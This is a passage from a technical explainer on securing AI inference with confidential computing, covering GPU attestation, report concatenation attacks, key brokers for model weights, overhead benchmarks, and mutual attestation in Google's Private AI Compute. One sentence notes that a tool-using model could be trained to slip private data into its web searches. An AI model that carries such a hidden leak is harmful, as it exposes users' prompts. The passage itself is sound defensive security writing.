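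Another way to combine attestation and binary authorization is to move the signature check into the protected machine. The launch measurement then covers a small program that blocks unsigned containers from starting, along with the public key and policy it uses. Evidence from the machine shows a remote party that the check is in force, and the provider can release new versions without updating the reference values each time. But the remote party learns less about what is running. It knows only that the key holder signed the software at some point and that the software satisfied the policy, so the policy has to exclude signed software that is no longer fit to run or never was.

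### Signed software that should not run

A signature on an old release stays valid, and its provenance stays true, after somebody finds a flaw in that release. An attacker who can deploy software can therefore bring the flaw back by deploying that release again. The fastest remedy is a deny list of bad versions. In *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of the Google book, Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn against keeping this list only inside the software it applies to. An attacker could install a slightly older release, whose shorter list would allow a still older one, and repeat this until the flawed version is back.

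They suggest giving each release a security version number, an integer that goes up only with important security fixes. The machine stores a minimum outside the software and refuses any release below it. Each release also carries the minimum that its makers want to enforce, and on starting, it applies the rule

stored minimum = max(stored minimum, release's minimum)

Suppose release 7 has a flaw, its security version is 3, and the stored minimum is also 3. Release 8 fixes the flaw and has security version 4, but its developers leave the minimum at 3 so that they can return to release 7 if the fix causes trouble. Once release 8 has proved stable, release 9 raises the minimum to 4. A machine that has run release 9 will refuse release 7 but can still return to release 8.

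The drawback is that the flawed version remains acceptable for a time, and the operator then loses a version it knew to be stable. An attacker who briefly controls the release process could also set the minimum version to the highest possible number and so block all normal updates. With attested servers, the verifier can more simply keep the minimum centrally or delete the old measurement from its list, so the servers don't have to store a number that a hostile host might reset.

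Test builds are harder to spot than old releases because they can be new. The same build system may produce both test and production versions, sign them with the same key and record equally accurate provenance for each, yet a test version might log whole prompts to help developers. The policy therefore has to state which builds are for production. Google's 2019 announcement describes a check that the code was intended for the deployment, and Block's metadata records whether an image came from the repository's main branch. A company that checks only signatures can use different keys for testing and production, as long as its build system never confuses them.

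Each rule of this kind takes work to maintain and can cause a legitimate deployment to fail. Google's engineers abandoned an early policy language because it was so flexible that the system couldn't give useful error messages. They replaced it with a very limited language, which made it possible to include instructions for fixing a rejected deployment in the error message.

An approved program can also do harm with unapproved settings. Spradlin and colleagues mention a front end configured to use a testing version of a backend. In an AI service, that could send real prompts to a machine with none of the production safeguards. An image signature doesn't prevent this, because the image is the same whatever settings the operator supplies at start-up. Google addresses the problem by putting configuration through the same review as code. On a confidential virtual machine, the attestation evidence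 can cover the settings as well.

Review slows every change, including urgent ones such as diverting traffic from a failing server, which is one reason to have an emergency procedure. Spradlin and colleagues also admit that not all configuration can be treated as code. Settings that an operator must be able to change quickly should not be able to expose data, whatever their value.

Interpreters are the most awkward case for AI systems, because so much AI software is written in Python. An interpreter is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions. The Python interpreter has the same hash and signature whether it runs the approved server or a script downloaded a minute ago. An admission controller can inspect the image and the start-up command, but not a script that arrives later. Loading a model file can also run code hidden inside it if the file uses Python's common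 pickle format.

The best remedy is to treat scripts as part of the program. The build system packages them into the signed image, the server reads its software from a verified read-only disk, and the image leaves out the shell and other unneeded tools. The server should load only model files that contain nothing but numbers. Developers then can't fix or inspect a live server, and each small edit to a script needs a review and a new build. Teams that experiment with machine-learning code many times a day will find this hard to accept, and Google's exemption for such work suggests that its own teams did. The restrictions also don't stop code that an attacker injects into the running server.

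An attacker who steals a signing key can sign any program, and a check that looks only at signatures will accept it. Spradlin and colleagues advise keeping the key in a management system that only the build system can use. The TanStack attackers didn't need a long-term key, though, because they could obtain signatures with a token they found in the build's memory. Requiring signatures from several separate parties adds protection. Lees and Chuvakin describe a policy under which the central build system, a vulnerability scanner and the quality engineers must all approve an image, so an attacker who takes over the scanner still can't deploy anything. However, each additional signer can delay a release.

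After a theft, the operator has to replace the key. For a routine replacement, Joyner and colleagues recommend accepting both the old and new keys until the new one has proved reliable. A thief's signatures would still work during that overlap, so an operator who knows about a theft has to move faster and risk an outage. Dropping the old key also invalidates every release that only that key signed. A spare machine that has spent years in storage may trust none of the keys that signed the current update, but signing new releases with both keys for a time allows such machines to catch up. Keys may also become forgeable without any theft if large quantum computers arrive. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization release notes*, the commercial product has supported signing keys designed to resist such computers since July 2026.

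Attestation limits the damage from a stolen signing key if the verifier's reference values are hashes of particular builds, because a forged program will have a valid signature but an unlisted measurement. If the verifier accepts anything the key has signed, the forged program passes. To avoid depending on any single key, an organisation can require several independent parties to rebuild each release from source and confirm that they get identical files. The Linux distribution Debian uses this model. It requires reproducible builds, and the rebuilders must finish before anyone tries to deploy the release, because a build can take hours and a deployment decision often has to take milliseconds.

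## GPUs, TPUs and the release of model weights

On a server that runs a large model, the main processor receives and schedules requests, while one or more accelerators, usually GPUs, hold the weights and do the arithmetic. AMD's and Intel's attestation reports cover the processor and the virtual machine but not the GPU. A confidential virtual machine can therefore run approved software and report the right measurement while a chip that the report doesn't cover does nearly all the computation.

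A virtual machine doesn't need to trust its network card or disk, because software can encrypt the data before they carry it. A GPU, however, has to compute on unencrypted data, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. With an ordinary GPU, prompts and weights therefore travel unencrypted over PCIe, the link between the processor and its add-on devices, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) warns that an untrusted hypervisor could leak them. An administrator could also load different firmware onto the GPU or swap the GPU for another one without changing the CPU's attestation report.

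NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

### How a GPU proves its state

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the mode works, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out the details by recording the traffic between the driver and an H100 and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents, so some of their account is inference.

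At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its built-in secret and measurements of the firmware, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The GPU certifies the attestation key with the first key.

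A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine then appraises the GPU:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the driver's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
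4. It uses those versions to download the matching reference integrity manifests, which are signed files from NVIDIA that list the acceptable measurements. It checks the signatures on these files as well.
5. It compares each record with the manifests. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state, in which it accepts work.

NVIDIA also runs a Remote Attestation Service that makes the comparison for the customer, using the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. According to the documentation of Prem, a company that serves AI models from protected machines, NVIDIA's service issues one signed token for the whole platform and one for each GPU. The platform token includes the client's nonce, and each GPU token includes the GPU's identifier, its firmware hashes and whether confidential mode is on.

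With the remote service, NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the correct measurements and delivers the verdict. Running the verifier locally removes NVIDIA only from the verdict, because the manifests and the revocation answers still come from NVIDIA.

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration. The programs the GPU runs come from the virtual machine, so only the CPU's evidence can show which model server sent them.

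### The encrypted path

A GPU normally reads its input directly from the computer's memory, but it can't read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. Data therefore goes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. When the GPU starts, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine runs a key exchange with it, and both sides derive session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for an H100, separated by direction and kind of traffic. The driver encrypts data before writing it to the buffer, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected region that takes up most of its memory. Each channel has a counter that goes up with every message, so decryption fails if the host replays an old one.

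The team tested how well an H100 keeps the host out with a program that read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which the host normally controls the GPU. In normal mode, 7.94% of the 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. The team asked NVIDIA what the 1,042 fields that are still readable do and why they have to stay open.

Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the encrypted path. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not the headers, so the host can observe the command traffic. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command, which may let it reorder, repeat or drop some commands. Large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so the host could use timing to infer how much data is moving. They report no leak of prompts or weights, but NVIDIA's CUDA driver, which moves most of that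 data, is closed-source, and they could only infer how it protects the data.

### Several GPUs at once

Models too large for one GPU are split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The H100's multi-GPU mode encrypts only PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted, and the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both NVLink traffic and memory. Unencrypted GPU memory is less of a concern because it is inside the chip's package, and an attacker would probably destroy the GPU trying to probe it.

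On Blackwell's B200 and B300 servers, NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, so eight of them hold about 1.46 terabytes. This is enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at up to a few trillion parameters. A model that doesn't fit has to use fewer bytes per parameter or be split across servers. Splitting it is awkward because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPUs of both servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how this affects performance.

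The next improvement, a scheme called Trusted I/O, removes the staging buffer by letting a GPU that has passed attestation read the virtual machine's private memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Linux received its first support for this in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver at the time still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

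Cloud companies have begun to offer the Blackwell version. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of Google Cloud confidential virtual machines that use the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU. They also say that Apple's servers in Google's data centres combine Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs.

### Two genuine reports from two machines

Suppose a dishonest operator owns two servers. The first runs the approved model-serving software in a genuine confidential virtual machine, but its GPU has confidential mode switched off. The second has a GPU with confidential mode switched on. A client sends a nonce and asks for evidence, and the operator returns the CPU report from the first server and the GPU report from the second. Both reports have valid signatures and contain the nonce. The client then sends its prompt to the first server, where the operator reads it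 as it travels to the GPU.

The same attack works whenever two roots of trust report separately on one machine. *CCxTrust* (2024), which deals with a processor and a TPM, calls it a report concatenation attack and proposes a single composite report.

As one defence, the measured software can check the GPU. If the virtual machine's image refuses to use any GPU that fails NVIDIA's checks, a CPU measurement that matches the image also shows that the GPU passed. The software must check the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted session, or the host could supply a report from a different GPU. The client still needs to know that the image contains this check.

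A second defence puts the GPU's evidence into the CPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of servers with many owners, none of whom the users can trust. Software inside each virtual machine collects the NVIDIA evidence and details of the machine, and places them in the field of the Intel quote that the guest can fill. Since the field holds only 64 bytes, the GPU's evidence has to go into a hash alongside the nonce and the public key, for example

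REPORTDATA = H(nonce || public key || GPU evidence)

The client receives the GPU evidence separately, verifies it, recomputes the hash and compares the two hashes. The operator with two servers now fails this check, because the measured software on the first server hashes only the evidence from its own GPU. *C8s* (2026) describes the version of Kubernetes that Confidential AI uses, which likewise includes the GPU's evidence in the node's combined report, with the CPU as the anchor.

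Prem keeps the reports separate and relies on routing. When a client asks for evidence, a router picks a group of GPUs for the model and returns one token for each GPU, along with a session ID. The client verifies the tokens and sends its prompt with the ID, and the router forwards the prompt to the same GPUs. The ID works once and expires after five minutes. The tokens prove the state of the GPUs, but the session ID is only an entry in the router's records, and a malicious router could send the prompt elsewhere. Prem's claim of cryptographic proof that the GPUs the client checked are the ones that processed the data is therefore too strong. The guarantee holds only if the router runs measured software, or if the client encrypts the prompt to a key that only the attested machine has.

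### Google's TPUs

Google calls its hardened TPU platform comparable to a typical TEE. It bases this claim largely on restrictions on software and people: attested software, Binary Authorization for Borg, no shell access and tight limits on logs and crash dumps.

These restrictions protect against the same insider as a TEE does, but they rely on software. A TEE's hardware keeps the host out even if all the host's software is malicious. A flaw in the software that enforces these restrictions can remove the protection, so the attestation has to cover every component that could reach the data.

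For accelerators without a confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that attaches the accelerator to a protected virtual machine so that only that machine can reach it. They warn that this isn't fully secure because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and that the accelerator also needs memory encryption, isolation and disabled debugging features. Whether the TPU platform is "comparable" depends on how Google handles each of these points.

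GPUs and TPUs also differ in who vouches for the machine. Any customer can follow an NVIDIA GPU's certificate chain, and NVIDIA is usually not the company running the service. Google designs the TPU, operates it and verifies its attestation evidence, which the user's phone never appraises.

### How a key broker releases the weights

A model's owner has more to lose from a fake server than any single user does, because anyone who copies the weights can keep them for good. The usual protection is to store the weights encrypted and give the key only to machines that pass attestation. The encrypted files can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) suggests shipping them as an encrypted container image, since companies already have the tools to distribute those.

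NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the release for Kubernetes, with each Pod in a small confidential virtual machine of its own. When the model server needs the key, the following happens:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts the key broker, a service outside it.
2. The agent collects the evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
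3. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which acts as the verifier.
4. The attestation service compares the evidence with its reference values and policies. It can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and the CPU's part to a similar service from Intel.
5. If everything passes, the broker sends the agent a token.
6. The agent uses the token to request the key for this model. The broker fetches the key from its store and delivers it to the virtual machine.
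7. The model server decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If the policy requires only the CPU's evidence, the broker will release the key to a virtual machine with an ordinary GPU, so the model's owner has to require both reports and the link between them.

The key also has to reach the right machine. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. After checking the evidence, the key service encrypts the weights' key with that public key. The host relays every message between the program and the key service but cannot read the weights' key. In practice, the key service often holds a second key that encrypts the weights' key, so the encrypted key can be stored next to the weights.

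Confidential AI narrows the policy further. Its broker releases the key only to a particular container image started with particular arguments. A Pod that runs another image, or the right image with other arguments, gets the encrypted disk but not the key. Without the check on arguments, a developer at the customer could start the approved program with a setting that made it write out the weights.

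Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider could edit the policy and decrypt the weights without attestation, and so could an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account. The owner can instead run the service on its own machine. Nobody at the cloud provider can change the policy there, but the owner has to write code that checks evidence correctly and protects the keys, and it's easy to make mistakes in both. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights in effect require this. However, the key is hard to keep across a restart, because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

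A company other than the one running the servers can also operate the verifier. Google Cloud now lets Confidential Space customers have Intel's service check the environment before they release any keys. This helps against a dishonest cloud provider, but not if that provider also runs the key store and its administrators can change the policy.

A key broker cannot take back a key it has released. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so a server that has passed keeps the weights in memory even if its owner later rejects its firmware. Removing a flawed image from the policy only prevents that image from getting the key again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to start, and recording each use of the key. NVIDIA also says its architecture does not protect against flaws in the model server or against an operator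 who shuts the server down.

### Which model answered

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a general loader that can run many models and contains no secrets. It rarely needs to change, which keeps the list of reference values short. But the launch measurement is the same whichever model the server loads, so it doesn't identify the model. The arguments in a policy like Confidential AI's don't identify it either, because an argument such as "load the model from the weights folder" specifies where the weights are stored but not which weights are there.

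One way to measure the weights is to put them on a verified read-only disk, so that the launch measurement covers them as well as the software. The measurement then identifies the exact model, but the owner has to publish a new reference value for every new version of the weights.

The loader can instead hash the weights itself and record the result, in a runtime register on Intel processors or in the 64 guest-supplied bytes on AMD's. The launch measurement then stays the same for every model, and the evidence still shows which one the server loaded. The loader has to copy the weights into protected memory before hashing them. If it hashed the file on the host's disk and then read it again, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

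The encryption key can also identify the model. If the owner encrypts each model under a separate key, in a mode that detects tampering, a server cannot use one model's key to load another. The key broker can therefore determine which model it has unlocked, but a client learns this only if it trusts the broker or can see the broker's policy. Using one key for several models would remove this link between key and model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against heavy key reuse because a single theft would expose more.

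If nobody measures the weights, the client learns that an approved server program is running on genuine hardware, but not which model answered. The provider could substitute a smaller model, a more heavily compressed copy or one with altered training. The prompt usually stays just as private, since weights that contain only numbers can't send it anywhere. A model with access to tools such as web search is an exception, because somebody could train it to put private data into its searches. Red Hat says the user should verify the model as well as the code that runs it, which is possible only if the evidence covers the weights.

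If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the correct hash and compare it with the measurement, although each compressed version has a different hash. If the weights are secret, the client has to trust the provider about which model the hash identifies. The client can still detect when the model changes from one day to the next, which users of commercial models usually can't do today.

### What the protection costs

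NVIDIA says confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal inference speed. Its test ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, using a modified version of the serving software SGLang. The test covered seven levels of load, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with short and long prompts. Throughput fell by 2% or less in only two of the fourteen results, and the average loss was about 4%.

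Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed outside check. They work for Confidential AI, which sells protected computing and so benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report the high ones. They ran each test on the same server, with eight B200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors, once with confidential computing on and once with it off, and changed nothing else.

| Test | GPUs | Loss of speed |
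|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | B300 server | 2.0 to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA: the same model, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | B300 server | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid: MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 8 B200 | About 3% |
| The same test | 4 B200 | 1.5% |
| The same model, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 8 B200 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% |
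| Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang, ten prompt and answer lengths | 1 B200 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 B200 | Each step takes 13% longer |

Much of the slowdown comes from starting work on the GPU, not from the arithmetic. Each time the CPU launches a small program on the GPU, it sends a command over the encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with the serving software vLLM, the server launched about 185 of these programs per text-generation step. These launches would add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the extra 2.28 milliseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured on a step that normally took 4.51. Bundling many launches into one command removes most of this delay.

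The 34 to 39% loss also comes from how SGLang copies tokens. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy makes the GPU wait. Moving the copy to a separate thread fixes this, but standard versions of the serving software didn't yet include the change, so a company that just turns on confidential mode may see the full loss.

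Encrypting NVLink cuts the speed of transfers between GPUs by 10 to 18%, and software can't remove this overhead. The slowdown matters most when a server processes a prompt, because the GPUs then exchange a lot of data at once. Generating the answer needs much less traffic, so the overhead is proportionally smaller for long answers than for short ones. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the performance loss and kept 94% of the throughput. Confidential mode did not increase the GPUs' power use.

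The encrypted path between processor and GPU slows a server most when it starts. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB a second on that path in different tests, against 51.6 without encryption. If Qwen3.5's weights were spread evenly across eight GPUs, each would receive about 50 GB. The transfer would take 5 to 14 seconds with encryption and about one without, though a slow disk could hide the difference. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine, and both would delay an operator who adds servers during a busy hour.

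## Mutual attestation between services

**Mutual attestation** is an exchange in which two services check each other's attested state before data flows between them. When an operator adds a server, the servers already running should not send it prompts just because it has the right address. In the earlier example, the front end and the orchestration server checked each other's credentials, and the front end closed the connection when the altered server had none.

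### Why a name is not enough

In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, which many companies use between their own services, the client presents one too, so each side can verify the other's name, such as "orchestration server".

The certificate doesn't depend on which software the server runs. If the private key is in a file on the server, an administrator can add a line of code that copies prompts and restart the server, and the altered program can read the same key. Every other service will accept the altered program because the name on its certificate is still correct.

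Mutual attestation usually uses a handshake like that of mutual TLS, but a server gets its credential only by passing attestation. The credential covers a key pair that the server generated inside protected memory. An altered program therefore gets no credential of its own, and it can't use the approved program's key, which existed only in that program's memory.

The front end checks the orchestration server because it is about to hand over a prompt. The orchestration server checks the front end because the answer will go back to whoever sent the request, and because an attacker who could send it requests directly would bypass every limit the front end enforces.

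### Passport and background check

In mutual attestation, each service is both an attester and a relying party. Birkholz and colleagues named their two attestation models after everyday procedures. The passport model is named after the way a traveller shows a birth certificate to the passport office once and then shows the passport at many borders. The background-check model is named after the way an employer contacts an applicant's former employers directly.

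In the passport model, each server gets a signed result from the verifier when it starts and renews it before it expires. When two servers connect, they exchange results. Each checks the verifier's signature and the expiry time on the other's result, and whether that result satisfies its own policy, without contacting the verifier.

In the background-check model, the two servers exchange evidence, and each forwards the other's to a verifier and waits while the verifier appraises it. The servers therefore don't have to understand the evidence, whose format differs between AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.

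The passport model is faster when servers connect often. Suppose 100 front ends each keep a connection to all 50 orchestration servers, for a total of 5,000 connections. With background checks in both directions, the verifier appraises evidence 10,000 times, and again whenever a connection reopens. With passports, it appraises evidence once per server, or 150 times, until the results expire.

Producing the evidence also takes time. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) tests a prototype that generates new evidence during every handshake, using a TPM and Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program. The median handshake took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 for ordinary TLS. About 171 milliseconds of the difference came from generating a key pair, which the ordinary handshake in the test did not require. Faster attestation hardware would shorten the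 handshake, but a service that opens thousands of connections would still have good reason to reuse a result.

Reuse makes the verdict older. A verifier can accept evidence only if

time of appraisal − time of evidence < limit

and the relying party can apply a similar limit to the result. The delays add up. If the verifier accepts evidence up to one minute old and its results last an hour, a server may rely on a state that another server reported 61 minutes ago. If the relying party checks the result only when it opens a connection, and then leaves the connection open for a day, the verdict may be more than 25 hours old. Birkholz and colleagues therefore warn relying parties not to keep using a connection after the result behind it has gone stale.

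A launch measurement stays the same until a restart, so a new appraisal helps mainly because the verifier uses its current lists. Since the last appraisal, the verifier may have removed a flawed image or learned that the manufacturer revoked a chip's key.

Three common ways to judge the age of evidence are timestamps, nonces and epoch IDs. Timestamps need no extra messages but require clocks that the servers can rely on, and a protected machine usually gets its clock from the host. Nonces need no clocks, but they add a round trip, and the sender has to remember each nonce until the reply arrives. An epoch ID is a value that a separate service sends to all parties from time to time. The attester includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier rejects evidence with an old ID. An attacker who can delay new IDs to one verifier can make it accept old evidence as new.

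| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals in the example | 150 for each lifetime of the results | 10,000 each time the connections open |
| When a server needs the verifier | At start-up and at renewal | At every new connection |
| Age of the verdict at connection | Up to the lifetime of the result | Usually seconds |
| Who sees the evidence | The verifier | The verifier and the peer |
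| When withdrawn approval takes effect | At expiry, unless servers also check a revocation list | At the next connection |

Attestation evidence can help an attacker because it reveals which firmware a machine runs and therefore which known flaws it has. In the background-check model, a server sends its evidence to any peer that requests it, before it has verified that the peer is genuine. If each server requires the other's evidence before sending its own, the exchange can't start, so one side's evidence has to be safe to reveal to an unverified peer. The passport model reduces the problem because the attestation result can omit the firmware details.

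In both models, the relying party must trust the verifier. It stores the verifier's public key, or that of an authority above the verifier, and accepts any result the verifier signs. For more assurance, the relying party can require evidence from the verifier before accepting its results, but then it needs reference values for the verifier and must be able to appraise the evidence itself.

The models can also be combined: a relying party can run a background check and then give the result to the attester, which presents it as a passport to other relying parties. Alternatively, each server can act as its own verifier, which removes the need for a separate verification service but requires every server to keep an up-to-date list of reference values.

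### Private AI Compute between its servers

Google also uses the passport model between its own servers. Its services already made on the order of ten billion remote calls a second in 2017, according to Google Cloud's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), so a separate appraisal for each call would be impractical. In Private AI Compute, Borg Prime is the verifier, and a token that it signs is the **workload credential**, the short-lived proof that a service has passed attestation. Anderson and colleagues describe how a server gets one and uses it:

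1. The server starts in its protected environment and generates a key pair.
2. It obtains an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. Borg Prime checks that the report comes from genuine hardware and that the software image is the right one.
4. Borg Prime signs a token over the public key. The token records that Borg Prime has verified, through remote attestation, that a genuine enclave running a specific image controls this key.
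5. When two servers connect, each checks the other's token with a root public key that Google installed on it through MPCA, an internal certificate authority. ALTS then proves that each server holds the private key that matches its token.

A server that fails step 3 gets no token and can't open a connection to the others.

The servers need the correct time because the tokens expire. If an attacker could set a server's clock back, the server would accept an expired token, perhaps one for an image that Google has since withdrawn. Google's servers therefore synchronise with an internal time service that uses cryptography to prevent forged replies.

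### How ALTS authenticates both sides

ALTS resembles mutual TLS, but Google began developing it in 2007, when TLS still supported old protocols that fell short of Google's security standards. The 2017 paper is the fullest public description of ALTS, but it predates Private AI Compute by eight years, so some details may have changed.

Each service has a certificate containing its identity and a public key g^a, where a is its private key. The certificate names a service rather than a machine, so Borg can move the service to another machine without changing its identity. When a service with private key a connects to one with private key b, four messages pass between them:

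1. The caller sends its certificate and a list of ciphers it supports.
2. The other service verifies the certificate and computes the shared secret g^(ab). From this secret and a record of the messages so far, it derives an encryption key and a separate authentication key. It replies with its own certificate and its choice of cipher.
3. It also sends a code computed with the authentication key. Only someone who knows a or b could have produced this code.
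4. The caller verifies the certificate, derives the same keys, checks the code and returns one of its own.

Anyone can copy a certificate, but a thief without the private key can't compute g^(ab), so the code in step 3 or 4 will be wrong.

Each service also checks who issued the other's certificate. Google gives all its production machines a policy listing which issuers may certify which identities. If an employee got a certificate for the network administrator's identity signed, every service she contacted would reject it because she isn't an authorised issuer.

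The keys in these certificates are reused across sessions, unlike the ephemeral keys in the exchange described earlier. An attacker who records traffic and later steals a key could decrypt every session from the period when that key was in use. ALTS can add ephemeral keys, but in 2017 it didn't do so by default. Google relied instead on replacing the certificates of running services about every two days.

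Static keys also let someone who steals the orchestration server's private key pose as the model server. The thief can combine the stolen key with the model server's public key to compute the shared secret that the two servers use, and the orchestration server would then send prompts to the thief. Google says it accepted this risk and mentions a variant of the handshake that avoids it.

Private AI Compute makes a service's private key harder to steal. In 2017, Borg's controller generated the key and sent it to the machine that would run the service, where an administrator with full control of the machine could probably have read it. In Private AI Compute, each server generates its key inside the enclave, and Borg Prime signs only the public key.

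Another ALTS default from 2017 would be unsafe for prompts. Between machines in the same Google-controlled site, ALTS normally protected data against alteration but did not encrypt it, although services could choose encryption. Google describes the channels between Private AI Compute's servers as encrypted, so the service must override that default if it still applies.

The other default is session resumption, which lets two services reconnect without a full handshake. Services with the same identity in the same group of machines shared a resumption key, so a caller could resume a session with a server it had never contacted. With attested servers, this is safe only if Google withholds the key from servers that haven't passed attestation. The published accounts of Private AI Compute don't explain whether or how it uses resumption.

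### The phone's separate route

A phone can't use ALTS this way, because it isn't part of Google's internal network and has no token from Borg Prime. The phone instead connects through the Oak session protocol, from Project Oak, Google's open-source project for attested services. The protocol builds on Noise, a framework for designing encrypted handshakes.

The phone's software contains a long-lived public key for the front end. The matching private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google service that holds keys and uses them for other services. When a front-end server needs to use the private key, it sends Keystore its token from Borg Prime. If the token is valid, Keystore performs the operation without examining the attestation report itself.

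In an Oak session, the two sides exchange attestation messages, then run the Noise handshake, then send data. Anderson and colleagues report that the handshake uses the NN pattern, in which both sides use only ephemeral keys. NN alone doesn't show either side who the other is, so the library has each side use a value computed over a hash of the handshake to prove that it controls its attested key. The attack in which a stranger relays somebody else's evidence depends on weaknesses in this link between the attested key and the handshake.

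The published accounts of the front end's long-lived key don't quite agree. Anderson and colleagues write in their overview that Keystore decrypts the phone's data for the front end. But no long-lived key can decrypt anything in an NN handshake, so the key probably authenticates the server instead. Google supports this reading by saying that phones communicate only with servers that can demonstrate control of a key. But Google also describes giving a secret key to the servers that pass attestation, which suggests that the key leaves Keystore.

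The difference matters if an attacker takes over a front-end server. If the key stays in Keystore, the attacker can no longer use it once the token expires and Borg Prime refuses to issue a new one. If the server has a copy, the attacker might steal it and impersonate the front end until Google replaces the key, which may require an update to the phones.

### How Google checks the phone

The front end also verifies evidence from the phone, including the state of the device and the integrity of the app. Anderson and colleagues found the logic sound apart from a weakness in how it checks certificate chains. These checks protect the service from fake clients and excessive use, but they don't protect the user's prompt, which is already on the phone.

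Checking a device usually means identifying it, but Google promises that a user's identity never travels with the data, so it uses a separate issuance server to check phones. Each phone has a certificate chain that its maker installed in a protected part of the phone. The issuance server sends the phone a signed, timestamped nonce, and the phone uses its installed certificate to produce a new chain that includes the nonce. The server checks the new chain, confirms that the phone hasn't made too many requests, and signs a token that the phone can use without revealing which phone it is.

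The trick is a blind signature. With an RSA key, the server signs a number t by computing s = t^d mod n, where d is secret, and anyone can check that s^e mod n equals t, where e and n are public. To hide t, the phone picks a random number r and sends t·r^e instead. The server signs that and returns

(t·r^e)^d = t^d·r (mod n)

and the phone divides by r to get t^d, a valid signature on a number the server never saw.

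Suppose a toy key has n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The phone's token is 8 and its random number r is 2, so it computes 8 × 2³ = 64 and sends the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 9. The server computes 9^27 mod 55 = 4 and returns it. The phone divides 4 by r to get 2, which is a valid signature on the token because 2³ = 8. The issuance server has seen 9 and 4, while whoever checks the token sees 8 and 2. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, nobody can match the two pairs, because a suitable r exists for any combination.

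The phone sends the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which opens a tunnel to the front end. The phone then repeats the token exchange with a nonce from the Noise session. The relay receives the phone's network address but can't read the prompt, and the front end can read the prompt but doesn't receive the address. Google and the relay company could identify users if they worked together.

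A determined user may be able to extract the keys from a phone in their possession and fake its attestation evidence. The damage would mostly be free use of the service, since a fake phone doesn't give anyone access to other people's prompts.

### What the phone takes on trust

The phone checks only the front end, which checks the orchestration server, which checks the next server. The phone never directly checks the orchestration server, the model server or the filters that screen the answer. Google calls this **transitive trust**. It lets Google add servers or reorganise the whole system without updating any phones, and a phone needs only one public key. If the phone appraised every machine itself, it would need evidence from each, along with reference values that change with every release.

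The user therefore has to assume several things that the phone can't confirm:

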